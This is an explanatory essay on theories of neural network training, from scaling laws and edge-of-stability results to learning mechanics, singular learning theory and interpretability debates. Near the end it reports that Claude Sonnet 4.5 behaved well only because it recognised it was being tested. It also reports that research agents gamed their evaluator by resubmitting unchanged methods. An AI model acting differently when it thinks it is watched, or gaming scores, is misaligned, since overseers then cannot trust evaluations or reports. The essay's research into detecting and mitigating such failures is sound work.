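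Cloud and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of their experiments, so it isn't a successful forecast either. But unlike most explanations of emergent misalignment, it has definite consequences for cases outside those experiments. It doesn't guarantee transfer when the teacher and student start from different parameters, and transfer between different models generally failed. One exception was transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which according to an OpenAI developer started from the same parameters. In another test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to copy a digit classifier's outputs on images of random noise, using only outputs that did not stand for any digit. When the two networks had started from the same parameters, the student then recognised more than half of the handwritten digits in a standard test.

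The theorem applies to one small step in which the student copies the teacher's full outputs, but the language models took many steps and learned from filtered samples of the teacher's text. The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, so it could not have predicted the 60 percent figure. It does not explain why some preferences transfer more easily than others. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported later in 2025 that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, were often enough to stop the transfer.

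## Is there a theory of neural networks that extrapolates?

The theorem about students copying teachers follows from the update rule, so it applies to networks that nobody has tested. Few other results about neural networks extrapolate the way the law of gravity does, from falling stones to the Moon's orbit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds only two sets of results in deep learning that extrapolate well: scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, and theories of very wide networks, which start from the mathematics of training.

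### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is an empirical formula relating a network's error to its size, data or computation. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives the constants as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these values, the formula gives the following predictions.

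| Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |

The largest models used for the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations. A loss of 1.921 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15 percent. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much computation, would raise this to about 16 percent.

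Forecasts of this kind can be accurate to within 1 percent. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the Marin team published a forecast of a 25-billion-parameter model's final loss before training it. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the result and used 1/300 of the computation of the training run. *Predict before you train* (2026) found the same regularity in models of particle collisions. A formula fitted to small runs predicted the loss of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times as much computation, to within 0.66 percent.

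But like the Titius-Bode rule, a scaling law has no parts that stand for anything in the system, so it is hard to tell when it will stop working. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. Developers followed this advice and trained models such as GPT-3 on too little text. Hoffmann's team later found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

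Hoffmann's constants are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the original study and got a data exponent of 0.3658 instead of 0.2849. For 1,000 times more computation, the original constants imply a model about 23 times larger, and the new ones imply one about 34 times larger. The method of counting parameters matters less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three different methods.

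In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that training settings such as the step size matter most. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. That law extrapolated well to models about ten times larger. Beyond that, small sampling errors grew, mainly because the data did not determine E precisely.

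They show the consequences by comparing two versions of the transformer, which differ in whether a layer that rescales the activations comes before or after each main step. With a separate E for each version, the fitted curves eventually cross, and the "after" version performs better beyond that point. With the same E for both, the "before" version remains better. Both pairs of curves fit the tested sizes about equally well, so the fits could not establish which version would be better at very large sizes. More generally, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty grows with distance from the fitted runs, and that changing the data or training method can change the curve itself.

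### From loss to abilities

People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but what it can do is harder to forecast. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If it gets each token right with probability 0.5, it answers correctly about 0.1 percent of the time. This rises to 11 percent at a probability of 0.8 and 60 percent at 0.95. A steady improvement in the loss can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden jump in accuracy.

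Measuring success differently can smooth such jumps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear relation to the loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Performance on some tasks even gets worse as models grow.

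*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts accuracy better than a standard scaling law by giving models varying amounts of help with each question. A small model that scores zero without help may score well above zero with some, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. The paper fits a formula for accuracy as a function of training compute and the amount of help, then extrapolates to a large model with no help. The median error for the largest models was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

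*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to forecast performance. The network can follow more varied trends, but it explains even less than a formula does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of initial training. Limits estimated from older models mostly held for newer ones, but the newer models kept exceeding them on mathematical reasoning.

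Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this regularity to compare designs, but they warn that it fails when the data change. A developer therefore can't use it to predict the effect of a new dataset.

### Deriving an exponent

A theory of scaling laws should derive the exponents instead of fitting them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the exponent that relates loss to the amount of data. They propose that more data helps a model mainly by letting it use words further back in the text.

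The theory starts from two measurements. The correlation between two tokens falls roughly as n^−β, where n is the distance between them. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward a minimum as the number of preceding tokens, n, grows, and the gap above that minimum shrinks roughly as n^−γ.

In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the noise, so the greatest useful distance n\* satisfies

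$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2}\quad\text{and therefore}\quad n^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss exceeds the minimum by about

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. With 100 times more data, the useful distance should grow about 14-fold and the excess loss should fall by a factor of about 2.3. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The researchers trained transformers on both datasets, and the losses were consistent with these predictions. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should change with more data, and the measured curves nearly coincided when the researchers rescaled them accordingly.

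This is good evidence for the theory, since the researchers did not adjust γ or β to match the exponent. But they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every long sequence of words is impossible. They also assumed that a network quickly learns to use whatever lies within the useful distance, and they expect this to fail for shallow networks. In their experiments that distance was a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000.

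The theory also doesn't explain why language has these statistics. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) argues from word frequencies to neural scaling, but each step requires further assumptions. Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues reported in 2026 that power-law scaling can appear even when the data have no obvious power laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they count Cagnetta's work as progress.

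### The edge of stability

Some results about training need no data at all. Suppose that near its lowest point the loss is a simple curve, ½kx², where x is a parameter's distance from its best value and k is the sharpness of the curve. The slope is kx, so a training step of size s changes x to

$$x - skx = (1-sk)\,x$$

Each step multiplies the error by (1 − sk). The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so k must be below 2/s. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20.

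| Sharpness k | Factor per step | Size of error after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 58 |

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of real networks during training. With many parameters, the relevant sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When they used all the training data for every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/s, where s is the step size, and then stayed near that value. This happened with three network designs and a range of step sizes. Halving the step size therefore roughly doubles the sharpness at which a network settles, so we can predict that sharpness for step sizes that haven't been tried.

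On a simple curve, a sharpness just above the limit would make the error grow forever. Real networks avoid this because their sharpness also depends on the parameters. In the loss ½yx², for example, the sharpness y is itself a parameter. The slope with respect to y is ½x², so training lowers y whenever x is not zero, and lowers it faster when x is farther from zero. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. If x starts at 1 and y starts at 21, x at first jumps from one side of zero to the other and grows in size. After ten steps its size is about 1.8, but y has dropped below 20, so the jumps begin to shrink. Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this self-correction in 2022. Later work by Cohen's group closely predicts the path of the parameters in experiments.

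Theorists have derived the limit of 2/s and have a good explanation of why the sharpness stays there. They have not explained why it rises, except in simplified networks. Their explanation is also less complete for the training methods developers use in practice, which estimate the slope from small batches of data and adjust the step size separately for each parameter.

### Step sizes for wider networks

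A related calculation helps developers choose the step size for a large model. A unit in a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose each input is about 1 or −1, and a training step moves each weight up or down by s. To raise the sum, training increases the weights on positive inputs and decreases those on negative ones, so every change pushes the sum in the same direction and the total shift is about sn. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would shift by only about s√n.

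| Inputs n | Shift if signs were random | Shift in training | Step size needed for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.00001 |

The middle two columns use a step size of 0.001, which is reasonable for the narrowest network but would destabilize the widest one. The shift stays the same only if the step size falls as 1/n.

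Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for every layer, including how large the initial weights should be. Their system, *maximal update parameterisation*, lets developers find good settings on a narrow network, which takes less computation to train, and reuse them on a wide one. In experiments with transformers, the best step size fell as the network got wider under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under theirs.

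Simon and colleagues point out that the mathematics describes networks as their width approaches infinity, so it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The rule derived for width also doesn't cover everything that affects the best step size. To account for the amount of training data, developers still largely depend on fitted rules. They often fit a straight line on logarithmic scales to results from smaller runs, with model size and training data as inputs, and extrapolate the step size from it. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that such lines hold only locally.

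### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see these results as part of an emerging theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe training through broad averages, such as the loss or the sharpness, instead of following every parameter. They group the evidence for it into five lines of research, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
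|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Informative limits | Infinite width | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of training settings | Step size and width | Laminar and turbulent flow |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar activations in different networks | Magnets and fluids near critical points |

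The exact solutions show what such a theory can explain. Take a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁w₂x, and suppose the right answer is cx. If the weights start out equal and very small, and training takes tiny steps, their product p grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(c-p)$$

While p is small, it grows exponentially, and faster when c is larger. Starting from 0.001, p gets halfway to its target after 1.3 units of time if c is 3, and after 3.5 units if c is 1. Larger networks of this type also learn the patterns in the data one after another, starting with the strongest. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones too, although the equation does not strictly apply to them.

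Theorists have learned that the behavior of an infinitely wide network depends on how they take the limit. In one version, each weight moves so little during training that the network's activations on a given input hardly change. Theorists can calculate what such a "lazy" network will learn, but unlike real networks, it doesn't develop new internal features. In the "rich" version, which is the basis of Yang and Hu's rules, the activations do change, but the mathematics is much harder.

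Simon and colleagues want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "fundamental" they mean that it should start from the rules of training, and by "humble" that it should be clear about where it stops working. The results so far meet some of these requirements in particular cases. The limit of 2/s, for example, is fundamental and predictive but far from comprehensive.

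Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In this analogy, psychology is the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. Physics underlies biology, but biologists don't use physics alone to work out what the liver does. Similarly, Simon and colleagues don't expect a theory of averages to identify what a model's parts mean. They hope it will show when common assumptions in interpretability are justified, such as that features correspond to directions in the activations.

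### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* is a more direct attempt to predict which solution a network will learn from its data. It starts from the fact that many parameter settings can have the same loss. If a neuron never becomes active, for example, changing its output weights doesn't change the loss. A solution that leaves many parameters free in this way corresponds to more of the possible settings, and it counts as simpler in the theory.

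The measure of complexity is the *learning coefficient*, λ. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so it stays below 0.0001 over a wider range, from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is lower, at 1/4.

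Most of the theory concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every parameter setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. After n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest *free energy*,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where L is the solution's average loss on the data. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30.

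| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,276 |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,345 |

With 10,000 examples, the learner selects the simple solution, although it fits the data less well. It switches to the accurate one at about 20,000 examples.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore warn that even if training data described exactly the behaviour developers want, a model might learn a simpler rule that gives the same answers in most cases. This matters because developers train models to behave well mainly by choosing data. They argue that patterns in the data shape the loss, which shapes the course of training, which shapes the algorithms inside the model and so its behaviour on new inputs. If researchers understood each step, they could choose data to produce a particular algorithm.

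Real training isn't Bayesian, so it might not follow the formula. The best evidence Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer that it does is a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues, who trained small transformers on regression problems that had both a general solution and one that memorised the training problems. Training first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moved to the memorised one, as the theory would suggest. This result is encouraging, but the experiment compares two solutions the researchers already knew. Nobody has used the formula to list the solutions a large language model might learn and predict which one it will learn.

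Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes a more practical use. Researchers estimate how a model's behaviour would respond to a slight change in the data, such as a little more computer code and a little less Wikipedia, rather than predicting the whole outcome of training. By measuring which parts of a small language model respond to which kinds of text, his group identified a known circuit without looking for it directly. The calculation is a first-order approximation, like the straight-line estimate for a steering vector, so it may fail for large changes. Hoogland hopes a few more terms will be enough to handle them.

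### Networks that memorise random labels

Earlier theorists tried to explain why networks do well on new data by showing that they can learn only fairly simple functions. If the set of possible functions is small enough, a function that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck, and will probably work on new examples too. They hoped to find a measure of complexity by which neural networks were simple enough for this argument to apply.

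In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took a standard set of photographs and replaced each label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, with the same training method and not much more training. They did no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no relation to the pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels.

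The same network and training method can therefore produce a model that generalises well or one that doesn't generalise at all. A measure of complexity that depends only on the network and the method has the same value in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, and any successful explanation has to refer to the data.

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, who reviewed Simon's paper in 2026, thinks that this experiment badly damaged the older theory, and that researchers working on its successor, learning mechanics, have mostly lowered their ambitions. In his view, they have mainly derived facts already known from experiments. He accepts that the rules for step sizes are useful, but notes that developers could have found them by trial or with a very simple model. The calculation for wide networks above is short, which supports his point about a simple model. But it is still a derivation,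 and it explains why the rule should hold at widths that nobody has tried.

Chan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers in learning mechanics do not try to find out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so their work couldn't be used to check whether a model is safe. He compares the field with the physics of the Sun in the 1930s, when physicists knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from. Deep learning has regularities like those between a star's mass and its brightness, but only the beginnings of an account of how training produces capable systems. A few days after his first review, Chan wrote that he had become slightly more optimistic about theories of wide networks in which features change.

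One reply to Chan was that the missing piece is a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but nobody knows how to derive that from the three tasks' loss functions. Without such a theory, it is hard to predict which abilities will change when a developer fine-tunes a model on one task. Hoogland also considers data the most important ingredient, because changing the training data gives a completely different model even if the design stays the same, while models with different designs often develop similar activations when they share training data.

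Chan answered that data alone can't explain generalisation, because a rock would not generalise from any amount of it. He also asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. Cagnetta's exponent already combines the two, since it depends on measured statistics of text and on an assumption about how quickly deep networks learn. It gives the rate at which the average loss falls, but not which algorithms the network learns.

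## When is prediction without a mechanism enough?

Nobody can yet derive which algorithms a large network will learn, but people have to decide now what to use networks for. An accurate forecast is enough for many of these decisions.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that an important class of policy decisions needs a forecast rather than an estimate of what a policy causes, which is what economists who study policy mostly look for. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day needs to know how likely rain is, whereas someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

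The difference shows up in a short formula. Let π be the payoff, x the action and y the outcome, here rain. Doing a little more of x changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi}{dx} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

An umbrella is only useful if it rains, so ∂π/∂x depends on y, and the person has to predict y. The term ∂y/∂x is the causal effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, but the decision to do a rain dance depends entirely on it.

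Suppose carrying an umbrella costs us 1 dollar in inconvenience and getting soaked costs 5. We should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent, and any forecaster with accurate probabilities will do, whatever method she uses. Now suppose a rain dance costs 1 dollar and rain is worth 5. The dance is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 20 percentage points. If villagers dance only when clouds gather, it might rain after 70 percent of dances and on 10 percent of other days. A good predictive model would then use dancing as an input, even though dancing has no effect on the rain.

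Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to hip and knee replacements for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so a patient who will soon die of something else gets the pain of the operation and little of the benefit. Doctors can avoid such operations if they can predict who will die soon, even if they can't say why. The researchers looked at deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, because the operation itself might have caused earlier ones.

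Bail is a harder case. American judges must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail based on what the defendant would probably do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, estimated that an algorithm's predictions could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people. The researchers needed causal reasoning to estimate this benefit, because the records did not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. They estimated that by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

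In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) compared the benefits of predictive algorithms with their cost to the government in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They estimated that an algorithm would produce large benefits and pay for itself in all four areas, but called for more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate adoption.

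Prediction without a mechanism needs care partly because people react to predictions. If a lender's model gives higher scores to applicants with several bank accounts, applicants will open more accounts, and the number of accounts will predict repayment less well. The lender has then changed the system it is trying to predict, like the government that acts on the Phillips curve.

### AlphaFold and instrumentalism

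A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence from DNA, but for decades nobody could reliably work out the shape from the sequence. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 worked out the shapes of most of the proteins, often about as accurately as laboratory methods. Its predictions for more than 200 million proteins are now in a public database, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026).

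AlphaFold doesn't give biologists a theory of folding that they could use to reason about a new protein themselves, but for many purposes they don't need one. Predicting a protein's shape does not alter it, and a laboratory can check any prediction that matters. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that the public won't mind the lack of a theory either. Americans spend more than $50 billion a year on two science agencies, about 250 times the budget of the national arts endowment, presumably for the treatments rather than the beauty of the theories.

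Instrumentalists would say that accurate prediction is enough. In his unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book, Andreas Osiander wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true if the calculations agree with observation. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend theories with unrealistic assumptions. For example, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by assuming that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as possible, even though that assumption is false.

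History partly supports this view. Newton's force of gravity has no place in general relativity, yet engineers still use his equations to send probes to other planets. If physicists keep replacing the hidden parts of successful theories, it may be safer to believe only the predictions. Gross notes in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology* that several philosophers see the debate about machine learning as a new version of this old dispute.

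But instrumentalism doesn't specify which predictions a model has to get right. When DeepMind released the AlphaFold database, it warned that nobody had validated the model for predicting the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, but AlphaFold might still predict the folded shape. An instrumentalist who also wants correct predictions about altered proteins, or about conditions nobody has tested, wants much of what other people want from a mechanism.

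### Accuracy against understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that in parts of neuroscience, the more accurate models give scientists less understanding. One of her examples is the decoder, a program that turns recordings from the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. A decoder from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for one direction of movement. It multiplies each neuron's direction by its firing rate and adds up the results. If a "down" neuron fires with strength 8, a "left" neuron with strength 3, and the rest are silent, the cursor moves down and about 21 degrees to the left. Anyone can see that more firing from the "left" neuron would turn the cursor further left, so the model passes de Regt's test of intelligibility.

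Some of its assumptions are false. For example, the neurons' preferred directions are not evenly spread. Neural network decoders don't need such assumptions and help users reach targets faster, but their makers can't describe in words how firing relates to movement. Similarly, simple models of vision predicted how neurons respond to dots and bars but failed on natural images, where neural networks do much better.

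Chirimuuta doesn't expect interpretability to remove this trade-off. Even if someone extracted the exact equation a network had learned, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old model, so a neuroscientist still couldn't see what changing one term would do. She concludes that understanding often comes from simplified models that are, strictly speaking, false.

She expects the trade-off where simple functions fit a system poorly and people need predictions outside the laboratory. Language fits that description reasonably well. She does not claim that the trade-off is universal, and Newton's theory is both accurate and intelligible. Her argument is strongest against the hope of understanding a whole large network at once. It is weaker against partial explanations, because people can sometimes reason about one part of a network that is opaque overall, such as the counting heads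 that help Claude decide when to start a new line.

Researchers can also use black-box and interpretable models together. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) accept that a black box may predict best, but want it to inform interpretable models instead of replacing them. They point out that a scientist can use a simple circuit model of a decision to ask what weaker inhibition would do, and learn from the cases where the model is wrong.

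### Evidence that links a model to its target

According to Gross, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. There is no such evidence for a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and it may be responding to grooming or the style of the picture.

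This is a convincing account of how an opaque model can help people understand skin cancer, but it is less useful for understanding the model itself. Gross distinguishes understanding the world with a model from understanding the model, and people who want to steer or retrain a network need the latter. They could not use medical evidence about lesions to predict what fine-tuning will do to the classifier.

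Gross adds that scientists often combine a learned model with a mechanism. His example concerns microRNAs, short molecules that reduce the activity of genes by binding to their messenger RNA. In 2019 Sean McGeary and colleagues trained a network to predict how strongly a microRNA would bind to a given sequence. They then used those strengths in a biochemical model to calculate how much the gene's activity would fall. Nobody could derive the binding strengths, so the network estimated them, much as Le Verrier estimated Neptune's mass by fitting.

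Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, goes further, arguing that no fitted model is free of theory. Her main example is AlphaFold. Its input includes related sequences from other species because biologists know that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other. Its designers also wrote a loss function that penalises impossible chemical bonds. Her example of failure comes from studies of gene activity in single cells, where biologists often reduce thousands of measurements per cell to a two-dimensional picture and look for clusters. They value the method because it seems to need no human assumptions. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew, the shape was unrecognisable in the picture, which also contained groups that did not exist.

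Gross replies that this kind of theory is mostly external to the model. Biologists used it to choose AlphaFold's data and design, but the trained network's parts still need not correspond to the causes of folding. Both points seem right. Knowing a model's assumptions is still useful because it suggests where the model will fail. AlphaFold relies on related sequences, and DeepMind found that its accuracy dropped substantially when fewer than about 30 were available. The designers of a language model assume far less about language, so knowing their assumptions is less helpful for predicting failures.

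### Do large networks have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have yielded little insight into how AI systems behave because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. They think a system as complex as a large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study large-scale patterns in its activations than work upwards from its smallest parts.

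A simple count supports part of this. Suppose a model has memorised 10 million unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. Each fact takes 10 bits to specify, so any complete account of the model's answers needs at least 100 million bits, about as much as the text of fifteen long novels. A telephone directory can't be shortened much either, yet it is easy to explain how one works. Similarly, although no short account can cover everything the model will say, a short account of how it looks up facts, or of why it sometimes lies, may still be possible.

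The essay was a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei had pointed out that AI predictions about proteins and DNA often give people no biological insight, and that interpretability had begun to help with this.

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering, wants researchers to judge their work by how well it performs on measurable tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared perfectly aligned, but only because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers did not need to understand the network in any detail to address this. They made a steering vector from prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it. The model then seemed to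 stop treating the situation as a test, which made the evaluation useful again.

Nanda's team learned a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders. The team spent months trying to improve general scores for how well the autoencoders broke up a model's activations, and learned little. It learned more from practical tasks, where the autoencoders performed worse than simple probes but were useful for finding unexpected hypotheses about a model. Nanda now recommends about two weeks of free exploration before looking for a task to test whether the results are true and useful.

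This is good advice where a suitable task exists, but the Sonnet example also shows how hard it can be to find one. Researchers can measure whether the steered model still mentions being tested, but not directly whether it now behaves as it would with real users. Steering vectors also often have side effects.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He mainly argues that understanding a mechanism matters most when behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. He also thinks progress is measurable, since researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the circuit still does the task. He and his colleagues had trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, and found small, readable circuits in them, such as one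 that matches quotation marks in computer code. But these were new models built to be easy to read, and the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network is still unexplained, and Gao's case for the value of full understanding is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can achieve it for a large model.

### Trial and error by AI agents

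Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that are the most impressive example so far of improving models without a theory of how training works. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of published methods, proposed a way to train the model and wrote the code. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agent saw the scores but never the test questions, and it was not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

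The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so they had to improve on every benchmark to score well. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third would score 19 percent, compared with 54 percent under an ordinary average. The table gives the agents' best results and the size of the larger model on which the researchers repeated each test. The results come from an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

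| Failure | Model (parameters) | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5 (2 billion) | 96% | 2× |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 82% | 4.5× |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5 (2 billion) | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 57% | 3.7× |
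| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 41% | 4.7× |
| Claims a source doesn't support | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 39% | 2× |
| Flattery | Qwen3.5 (2 billion) | 26% | 2× |

The gains carried over to an unseen benchmark for all ten failures. For almost all of the failures, they also carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

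These gains depended on the variety of the benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on hidden instructions with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, so it made the model worse on the second. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made gains that hardly carried over to other tests. Higher scores also stopped helping at some point. For deception, a method from the middle of the rankings did as well in the simulated conversations as the winner, though the researchers checked only four methods.

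The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

The agents also used some results from interpretability research. To make models resist jailbreaks, they edited a direction in the activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests. They didn't need to fully understand how refusal works, because they could use the benchmarks to check whether the edit worked.

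In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released model. This is weaker evidence than the results for small models, because the agents optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation used for the final score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only ten failures, that they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

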